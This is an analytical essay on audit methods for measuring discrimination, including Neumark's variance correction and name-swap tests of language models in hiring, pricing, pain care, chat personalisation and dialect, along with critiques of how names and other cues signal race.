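Here q is the applicant's quality on paper, t is the threshold, and σ is the spread of unseen quality in the applicant's group. γ is zero for group A and negative for group B if the employer marks B applicants down. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability.

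Suppose there is no penalty, so γ is zero for everyone, but unseen quality has a spread of 1.5 in group A and 1 in group B. The callback rates then depend on which applicants the researcher happened to create:

| Quality on paper | Group A | Group B | Apparent discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the threshold | 25% | 16% | 9 points against B |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1 above the threshold | 75% | 84% | 9 points in favour of B |

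Applicants who look weak on paper clear the threshold only if their unseen qualities are unusually good, and applicants who look strong miss it only if theirs are unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the more varied group. The audit can also miss a real penalty. If the employer marks B applicants down by a third of a unit, strong applicants from both groups get callbacks 75% of the time.

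Neumark's correction needs applicants of different strengths. If a group's unseen qualities vary widely, a better résumé changes its callback rate less, because the résumé accounts for less of the total. In the table, two extra units of quality on paper move the value inside Φ from −1 to +1 for group B, but only from −0.67 to +0.67 for group A. The ratio of those movements, 1.5, is also the ratio of the spreads in the groups' unseen qualities. Once the researcher knows this ratio, the formula gives the penalty, which here is correctly zero.

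The correction assumes that a given qualification raises perceived quality equally in both groups. An employer who gives Black applicants less credit for the same certificate would violate that assumption, and the method would misclassify some of the discrimination as a difference in spread. A researcher can test the assumption with several qualifications, because a difference in spread should shrink the effects of all of them by the same proportion.

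The correction strengthened Bertrand and Mullainathan's conclusion when applied to their data. The uncorrected gap was about 3 points. Neumark estimated that employers' lower valuation of Black applicants accounted for a gap of 5 to 9 points, which a difference in spread partly offset, though the offset was not statistically significant. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), reanalysed the ten studies with suitable data. The housing findings held up, but just over half of the estimates in the labour market studies fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

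Neumark says that, as far as he knows, legal scholars have not treated decisions based on a group's variability as discrimination. Kline and colleagues take the broader view that an employer whose decision depends on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive. Their view seems better, because federal regulations, which Neumark and Rich quote, require employers to consider people on the basis of their individual capacities and not on characteristics "generally attributed to the group", and variability is such a characteristic. On that reading, the objection affects how far a gap generalises to other applicants, but a real gap is still evidence that the applicants tested were treated unequally.

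### Exact pairs and qualification levels

Several of the old difficulties disappear when a language model makes the decision. No testers are involved, so differences in their manner cannot affect the result. A human recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and rely on random assignment to balance them. A model that handles each request separately can receive the same résumé under both names. Heckman also objected that audits sample the average firm, while the marginal firm determines how much discrimination workers face in the market. This objection does not apply when the question concerns one model.

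The gap that a paired audit finds in a language model still depends on how qualified the test résumés are. It is an open question whether training gives a model anything like an estimate of how widely a group's unseen abilities vary, but a cut-off score can create the same kind of dependence without one. Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100, passes those with 70 or more, and takes off 2 points for a group B name. If every résumé in the test scores between 85 and 95 under an A name, all of them pass under either name and the gap in pass rates is zero. If the scores are spread evenly from 60 to 79, the same penalty makes the résumés at 70 and 71 fail under a B name, and the gap is 10 percentage points.

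A tester should therefore report the gap at several levels of qualification, and record scores as well as decisions. In this example, the scores would reveal the 2-point penalty at every level. To estimate how the model behaves in use, the tester should also match the test résumés to the employer's real applicants in strength. Neumark and Rich note that this would also remove the Heckman-Siegelman bias. An employer that audits its own model knows who else applied for a job, which field researchers rarely know.

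### From a name gap to a finding about real use

A reader who goes from "the model scored these résumés lower under Black names" to "this model discriminates against Black applicants" relies on five premises:

1. The name conveys the group to the model.
2. The name conveys nothing else that affects the result.
3. The inputs and the format of the question match real use.
4. The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.
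5. The harm runs through perceived group membership.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the name as a cue, and premises 3 and 4 are about the test conditions. If all four hold, the name gap measures how much the model's response to perceived group changes the outcome in real use, which is enough to support a finding of unequal treatment. The fifth premise is needed when someone treats the gap as a measure of the whole harm, especially if they take a gap of zero as proof that there is no harm.

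The fifth premise often fails, as it does for the model that rejects everyone with a career gap. A tester can check it by comparing the name gap with the difference in selection rates among real applicants.

Gaebler and colleagues ran a paired audit on their Texas teaching applications and also compared selection rates at a cut-off of 4. The gap in selection rates was imprecisely estimated, but it ran in the opposite direction from the gap in the paired audit. They describe a paired audit as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact, meaning that it understates the problem. That is true of the career-gap rule, but a paired audit that shows a gap in favour of the group that fares worse overall is a poor guide to disparate impact, whether the impact is large or small.

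The care they took in building the pairs also shows why an audit can miss so much. A college can signal race, as a historically Black one does, so they replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. They also masked references to spouses and children. Such details might otherwise have contradicted the new name. But if a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, or people who mention their children, an audit built this way can't detect it, because neither version contains the detail.

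The difference that remains after accounting for the name gap could still involve perceived group membership, since a model can infer race from other details. To check, a tester can keep the group fixed and vary the suspect detail, for instance by stating in both versions that the applicant is Black and changing only the college. The college then adds little information about race, so any remaining difference probably comes from how the model rates the college itself, which would point towards disparate impact. If the difference disappears once race is stated, the model was probably using the college as a proxy for race, which looks more like disparate treatment. The result is suggestive at best, because stating race may itself change how the model responds.

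### Evidence of treatment, not impact

Even if the first four premises hold and the name gap is beyond doubt, the gap is evidence about disparate treatment. A paired audit gives both applicants the same diploma and work history, which removes the differences through which a neutral requirement causes disparate impact. If a name counts as a neutral feature, as Haim and colleagues hold, the audit still measures only the impact of using names.

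The gap that Kline and colleagues found would pass the four-fifths rule, yet they regard any influence of perceived race on the decision to contact an applicant as a violation of the Civil Rights Act in principle. But they say it is unclear whether audit statistics alone would win a disparate treatment case, and they describe the legal standing of organisations that test employers as unresolved. Neumark had written a decade earlier that US courts allow such organisations to bring claims. Both sources cite EEOC material from 1996.

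Kline and colleagues add that an employer could offer evidence of equal treatment in its defence, but would probably need more, because an audit can miss bias at later stages of hiring or among applicants unlike those it tested. Such evidence would help an employer even less against a disparate impact claim.

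## What name-swap tests of language models have found

The first large name-swap tests of chatbot models date from 2023 and 2024. Some found that models treated people with Black or Hispanic names worse than people with White names, while others found the opposite. Larger tests in 2026 mostly found small gaps or none. When recent models did show a racial gap, it usually favoured Black applicants or patients.

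### The early tests

Haim and colleagues asked GPT-4 for advice on behalf of a user dealing with a named person. They used ten first names each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, chosen from a survey of which race people associate with each name. All the White names had the surname Becker and all the Black names had Washington. In one prompt, the user wanted to buy a bicycle and asked how much to offer. Given only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested an average of $154 for White names (confidence interval $147 to $161) and $74 for Black names ($71 to $77). White men accounted for most of the gap, with an average of $226, compared with $86 for Black men, $81 for White women and $61 for Black women.

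The researchers repeated the question with a description of the item, and again with an estimate of its value. They did the same for a car and a house:

| Average offer, Black / White names | Name only | With description | With valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| House | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |

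In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, suggests that if Black sellers' cars sell for less in the online advertisements a model trained on, the model will reproduce that pattern when it has little other information. The bicycle results fit this explanation because adding a description almost eliminated the gap, but the house results show that a description can also create one. In some replies, GPT-4 stated that it assumed the White person lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

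Adding a figure to the prompt does not always remove the bias, although Nyarko says that one such as a book value does so consistently. Given only names, GPT-4 estimated that Black and White candidates for a city council each had a 43% chance of winning. When the prompt added a biography and the $300,000 that the candidate had raised, the estimates were 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White candidates. A fundraising total is a much weaker guide to the result of an election than a book value is to what to offer for a bicycle.

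An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write emails telling job applicants the outcome of their applications. The prompts didn't specify the outcome, so the models had to choose one. The researchers combined 300 first names with 820 prompts and collected more than two million emails. A classifier without access to the names then sorted the emails into acceptances and rejections. Depending on the model, the highest and lowest group acceptance rates differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models, and Black women had the highest rate in three.

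Those averages include results that point in opposite directions. When the prompt said nothing about qualifications, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 accepted 34.8% of Black women and 30.6% of White men. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 33.1% of Black women and 37.1% of White men. As An and colleagues acknowledge, employers are unlikely to let a model invent their hiring decisions. The test therefore measures a model's tendencies more than the effect of any plausible product.

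Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, found gaps in the opposite direction. They had a language model draft 70 scenarios that each ended in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to make a job offer or issue a tourist visa, and put them to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. One set of prompts stated the person's age, race and gender, and another gave an age and a name. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes" and measured gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a "yes" to the chance of a "no". A gap of 1.0 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%.

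When prompts stated a person's race, gender or age, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. Eloundou and colleagues estimated from the published chart that the advantage for women was about 0.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. When prompts used names instead, the racial gaps were much smaller and the one for Black names was not statistically significant, so the evidence for racial differences comes mainly from the stated labels.

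Tamkin and colleagues intended "yes" to be the good outcome in every scenario, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two where it is not. One asks whether to block a caller's future calls, and the other asks whether to permanently suspend an account. A group that gets more "yes" answers to those questions is worse off, though the method counts it as favoured. Two scenarios out of 70 are unlikely to change the averages much.

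Gaebler and colleagues also found that models gave higher scores to minority versions of teaching applications. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, with names from North Carolina's voter file. The models scored women moderately higher than men. Models from the French company Mistral showed smaller racial gaps than the others. With GPT-3.5, the general pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or moved the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. They changed the district to check whether the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

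### Fourteen models and the claim of a reversal

These studies used different tasks, so they can't show whether models changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, fourteen models released from 2023 to 2026 screened the same 24,024 pairs of Black- and White-named candidates. A positive gap in the table means White names got more "yes" answers. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the two names got different answers.

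| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | Gap in points (95% interval) | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | 3.7% |
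| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 4.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 5.6% |
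| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 5.9% |

(The study dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5 favoured White names by about as much as the employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment did. None of the thirteen later models favoured White names, and seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

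The study's data show only that GPT-3.5 behaved differently from the later models on this task. The study describes this as a reversal in the direction of bias across model generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in the panel, so the difference could come from its age or from something else about it.

Other tests of models from the same period make a general reversal less likely. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured minority groups when Tamkin and colleagues stated race explicitly. Gaebler and colleagues found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 rated minority and female applicants higher. In the email test by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted about 26% of both White and Black applicants, and 27% of women compared with 25% of men. GPT-3.5 therefore favoured women in two of the three hiring tests and men in the other.

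There is no steady trend among the later models either. The two largest gaps in favour of Black names belong to a model from July 2024 and one from April 2026. The study suggests that developers first overcorrected an inherited bias and then moved towards neutrality as their methods matured. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 do not.

The sizes of the models' gaps are hard to compare because their "yes" rates differ. GPT-3.5 advanced nearly everyone, so its gap comes from the few candidates it rejected. That gap is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's in percentage points but larger in log-odds (about 0.26 versus 0.12). GPT-oss-120b answered "yes" 13% of the time in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The study used the same prompt for both and doesn't explain the difference, so that model's results deserve less weight.

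### Pain management advice

In the United States, doctors give minority patients less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn the same pattern. An earlier study found such differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate the training used to turn text predictors into chatbots. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested for these differences in 17 newer models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 24 configurations, and collected 58,080 responses.

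The models read six acute pain cases that the researchers had prepared with a language model, and most also read 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes, identified by a stated label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. For each case, Young and Matthews compared the models' answers for every other patient with their answers for a White man.

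None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. However, 672 of them could not have, because they used only the six prepared cases, and the smallest p-value the test can produce with six cases is 0.031. The 50 clinician-written cases provide better evidence. On those, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

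The opioid results are less conclusive. Young and Matthews could establish that groups' chances of being offered an opioid differed by less than five percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons. Nine configurations offered opioids to at least 95% of the White men, so other groups could hardly be offered them more often. When the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each configuration and outcome, six differences remained statistically significant, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about ten points more often than to White men. All six differences came from prompts that stated the patient's race rather than signalling it with a name.

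Young and Matthews also repeated prompts unchanged to measure random variation. One small Mistral model gave a different pain rating in 35% of repeats. Across all configurations, changing the patient's identity altered answers a median of half a percentage point more often than repeating the prompt did. The choice of model mattered far more, as the share of responses giving the White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

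### When the name belongs to the user

In the tests above, the name belongs to someone the model is judging. Eloundou and colleagues instead tested how ChatGPT's answers change with the name of the user, which the system had in about 15% of users' chats at the time. They sorted 1.1 million real requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter, and generated answers under different names. Because the answers were free text, they needed a way to grade pairs of them.

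The grader was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. To compare women and men, the researchers gave it the request and two answers without saying which name had produced which. It had to choose one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. The researchers asked twice, with the answers in opposite order, and averaged the results because graders can favour whichever answer comes first. In an earlier version, they told the grader which answer went to whom, and it rated nearly every difference harmful, even when they swapped the labels.

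Random variation can also look like stereotyping. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, and the model interprets this as early childhood education half the time and as electrical engineering the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering. In another quarter, the reverse happens. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

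In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the models tested. Rates were higher in open-ended tasks such as story writing, where GPT-3.5 exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Accuracy, clarity and other measures of answer quality did not differ significantly by the user's gender or race. Stereotype ratings were generally lower for race than for gender, with exceptions such as recommending Asian restaurants to users with Asian names.

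The gender figures are more reliable than the racial ones. When human raters judged a sample of the same pairs, their average ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for Black-White comparisons and 0.34 for Hispanic-White ones. Using models from Meta and Anthropic as graders did not substantially improve agreement with the human raters. Even a low rate affects many answers in a service with hundreds of millions of users, since 0.1% of a million answers is 1,000. Like other name-swap tests, the method also doesn't detect differences that don't depend on the name, such as worse answers to people who write in a particular style.

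### Why the directions conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. GPT-4 offered Black sellers less for a bicycle and gave Black council candidates worse odds, but it ranked Black basketball players higher than White ones and was among the eight models that generally favoured minority applicants for teaching jobs. Questions about prices or elections require the model to predict how other people behave, so an accurate answer will reflect any racial inequality in that behaviour. Hiring questions require it to judge the applicant, and developers have probably worked harder to prevent bias in hiring than in bicycle prices. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than the idea that each model is biased in a single direction.

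The outcome measure affects the size of a gap and sometimes whether one appears. Haim and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions are too coarse, so they asked for dollar amounts and probabilities instead. But an open question about a bicycle of unknown quality lets the model answer almost anything, which is when a stereotype can influence the answer most. At the opposite extreme, Young and Matthews ran a pilot that told four models how the patient rated the pain. Two of the models copied the patient's number every time, and the racial gap in ratings was exactly zero for three of the four. Young and Matthews removed the number from the main study because a copied rating cannot reveal a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings with rankings and found that the format of the question can matter as much as the name.

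Results can also depend on which names a study uses. Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, by up to 0.12 points. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White male names Young and Matthews used. The average gap was 0.13 points against Greg Baker and 0.01 against Todd Walsh. A study that used only Greg Baker would have attributed to race a gap that may be specific to that name. Haim and colleagues guarded against this by using 20 first names for each race, but they used only one surname per race, so they can't separate the effect of race from that of "Becker" or "Washington". Other cues, such as dialect, can produce different results.

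Post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, is the usual explanation for differences between generations. The best evidence comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who graded four models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. Unlike a comparison of GPT-3.5 with its successors, this comparison holds the underlying model fixed, but it covers stereotypes in chat rather than hiring decisions.

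It is less certain whether post-training can push a model past neutrality. Tamkin and colleagues guess that the people who rated Claude 2.0's answers in training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or that the model may have overgeneralised from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. Either could explain why many later models favour Black and female applicants. Testing these ideas would require access to intermediate versions of a model, which outside researchers seldom have.

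### Where name-swap tests have worked

Name-swap tests have been most convincing when the gap was large and the task well defined. In the bicycle test, prices differed by a factor of two, and Haim and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. When they averaged each name's results across all the scenarios except sport, Black names did systematically worse, so the gap did not depend on a few unusual names. When GPT-3.5 gave different results for the two names in a pair on the hiring task, the White name did better in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. Chance could not plausibly produce either the bicycle or the hiring result, and anyone planning to use those models for those tasks would have had good reason not to.

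The tests also suit regression testing, which means rerunning the same inputs on each new version of a system to see what has changed. Doubts about whether a prompt is realistic matter less here, because both versions get the same prompt. If an employer had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini on the hiring task, the gap would have moved by 2.7 points, several times the margin of error, from favouring White names to slightly favouring Black ones. The share of candidates advancing would also have dropped from 91% to 48%, probably a more urgent problem for the employer. After Eloundou and colleagues' study, OpenAI added internal evaluations so that its teams could track and reduce stereotyping.

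Changing a model's settings is also a reason to rerun the test. Young and Matthews found that OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B recommended the high opioid dose 16 to 19 points less often when they raised its reasoning effort. The differences between patients barely changed, but the employer or hospital wouldn't know that without testing the configuration it uses.

Because everything except the name stays fixed, a tester can also change one part of the prompt at a time to find which part produces a gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and found that inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while language about cultural fit put non-White candidates at a disadvantage. Tamkin and colleagues found that emotional wording widened the gaps in Claude 2.0 and a formal list of facts narrowed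 them.

Researchers can use the same procedure to test whether a fix works. When Tamkin and colleagues told Claude that the law did not allow it to consider protected characteristics, the average gap fell to about 0.15 in log-odds. The model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instruction had not made it answer every question alike. When Gaebler and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination, the gaps persisted.

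## What a name tells the model

A name gap measures the effect of race on a model's answers only if the name conveys the person's race to the model and nothing else that affects the result. These are the first two of the five premises behind a finding of discrimination. They are hard to satisfy together, because the names people most readily recognise as Black also tend to suggest someone poorer or younger.

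### How researchers choose names

Researchers build most name lists from public records, such as birth certificates or voter files, by keeping the first names that belong almost entirely to one group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) used a name only if 90% of the people who had it in North Carolina's voter file belonged to the intended group. Such names are unusual. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State from 1994 to 2012 had a first name that Black mothers used more often than White mothers. A test built on distinctive names therefore leaves out the names that most Black applicants have.

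Records show who has a name, but not what race other people associate with it, so the next step is to survey people. Gaddis showed 7,881 people names from a set of 200. They recognised the Black first names as Black 75% of the time when no surname followed, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one. Researchers had first tested the names on people in only 17.5% of 89 field experiments that used names to signal race.

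An experiment's result can depend on how clearly its names signal race. Gaddis compares three experiments on how employers value for-profit degrees, run at about the same time and in many of the same cities. The one that found no racial discrimination gave its Black applicants ordinary or White first names and Black surnames. The experiments differed in other ways too, but many employers may not have realised that these applicants were supposed to be Black.

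### Class, age, religion and foreignness

In the New York records, about 92% of the children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. People in the survey recognised names as Black 92% of the time when the least educated Black mothers favoured them, but only 60% of the time when the most educated did. A tester who picks the best-recognised Black names will therefore mostly get names that also suggest a poorer background.

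People infer social class from names. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Respondents thought that people with Black names had less education and income than people with White names, and that people with Hispanic names had even less. When the researchers stated the person's degree in one survey, respondents still placed Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller when the degree was from an Ivy League university.

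People may notice class in a name without acting on it. Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* used an audit with many aliases to test whether people responded to anything other than race, and Crabtree and colleagues cite it as evidence that class signals did not influence behaviour. With a language model, the tester can check this directly by running the same résumé under both DaQuan and Jabari. If DaQuan does worse, race can't be the whole explanation, and neither can class if Jabari also does worse than a White name whose bearers have similarly educated mothers.

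Names also suggest an age. In a survey reported in *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020), participants estimated that the average Deloris was 67 and the average Cayden was 16. They also judged the Black names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment to be significantly younger than the White ones. None of the 228 names in the survey suggested someone both old and Black, so a tester would struggle to remove this age difference by choosing different names.

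Other names suggest that someone is foreign or belongs to a particular religion. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that a person was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic rather than White. Choosing the most distinctive names can make this problem worse, because common names tend to be shared between groups. In recent tests of language models, lists of distinctively White men's names include Yitzchok, Shlomo and Evangelos, and lists of Black names include Mamadou, Fatou and Mohammad. A difference in how a model treats those lists could be a response to religion or immigration as easily as to race.

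Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, asked people to rate 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender. Using many names per group averages out the quirks of individual names, but not traits that differ between the groups on average, such as class, so a tester has to match the name lists on those traits or vary the traits separately.

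### Four cues for the same group

If a name works only by telling the model someone's race, any other cue for the same race should lead to the same conclusion. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this on questions that users ask about their own health, pay and legal position, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The correct answer never depended on the user's race or gender. From 501 original questions they built 14,440, and adding the cues produced 14.8 million prompts. Three models answered them: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the open-source OLMo 2 7B. There were four types of cue:

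- **Names.** A line of stored memory gave the user's first name, drawn from one of three lists.
- **Dialect.** A language model rewrote the question in African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 components of the rewritten questions and corrected two.
- **Dialogue history.** An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American preceded the question.
- **Explicit labels.** A line of stored memory described the user as, for example, a Black male.

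For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then calculated how closely the shifts from two cues matched across questions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same group | 0.99 |
| Dialogue histories from different datasets, same group | 0.92 |
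| Names and explicit labels, same group | 0.84 |
| Dialogue history and other cue types, same group | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cue types, same group | 0.49 |
| All different cue types, same group | 0.66 |
| Black and White versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue affected the answers more than the group it signalled did. In a small rerun with GPT-5.2, the average suggested salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the cue. In the main test, GPT-5.2's average suggestions for Black and White users differed by less than 2% under any one cue.

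The prompt's format probably explains much of this. Black and White names changed the answers in almost exactly the same way, so most of the change must come from adding a line with a name in it. A dialogue history makes the prompt four to seven times as long, which could change the answer regardless of who wrote the dialogue. The correlations show that cues aren't interchangeable, but they provide little evidence about bias.

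The ratio of Black to White outcomes under the same cue is a better measure of bias, because both versions then have the same format. The exception is dialect, which is compared with the original question in standard English. The outcome is the share of "yes" answers for health and legal questions and the average figure for salary questions. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios across cues.

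| Black/White ratio across cues | Health | Legal | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.999 to 1.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 1.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

When users asked GPT-5.2 whether someone had broken the law, some cues made a "yes" more likely for Black users and others made it less likely. In eight of the nine model-task combinations, two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender. With this many prompts, a reversal can involve very small gaps, as in Llama's legal advice, where the highest ratio rounds to 1.000. Still, two testers who used different cues could have reported biases in opposite directions.

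Tonneau and colleagues also compared the conclusion from each cue with the conclusion that most cues supported. The two differed 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The researchers describe these figures as how often a single-cue audit would get the direction wrong, but the figures include cases where one cue shows a gap and the majority shows none. Conclusions from names seldom differed from the majority, but this is weaker support for using names than it seems, because three of the seven or eight cues that determined the majority were name lists.

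Weeber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing seven models with six cues, none of them dialect. Results correlated strongly across cues overall, but the disparities between groups differed by cue and were largest for the most explicit cues. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question when the prompt contained no information about the user. The answer changed to "no" when the prompt described the user as a woman or a man, but stayed "yes" for a non-binary person. When users stated their own gender, the answer was "no" for all three. When the prompt gave a name instead, the answer was "yes" only for the man.

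### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that models often fail to infer race from names. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from explicit labels, but only 9% to 36% from names, depending on the list. Llama identified 5% to 11% from names, and OLMo identified none.

A name test can understate a model's bias if the model doesn't recognise many of the Black names as Black. Suppose a model marks an applicant down by 20 points whenever it takes the applicant to be Black, and never makes that assumption about White names. If it recognises 36% of the Black names, the average gap is about 7 points. If it recognises 9%, the gap is less than 2 points, which a small test would miss. These figures are rough, because the race a model guesses when asked may not match how it treats people when it isn't asked. Still,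 a tester who finds no gap should check whether the model recognised the names.

Weak recognition of a cue can shrink a gap but can't reverse it. A reversal requires cues that differ in something besides strength. Models may have learned to respond carefully to a stated race, or a cue may bring other features with it. In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, the reading level of the prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. OLMo never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, including salary suggestions 8% lower than for the standard English version. It was apparently responding to the wording itself.

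### Dialect and stated identity

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in two dialects or languages. The researchers prompted twelve versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to make predictions about the writers of tweets in African American English or standard English, without mentioning race. In one set of tests, they paired each tweet in African American English with a standard English tweet that had the same meaning.

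The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

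When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". The researchers attribute this difference to training on human feedback, which targets openly racist statements and seldom includes examples in dialect. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, which did not, but its associations with the dialect were no better. The two models may differ in other ways, and both are now old. The conviction rates are not a reliable forecast of what a current model would do with a real case file.

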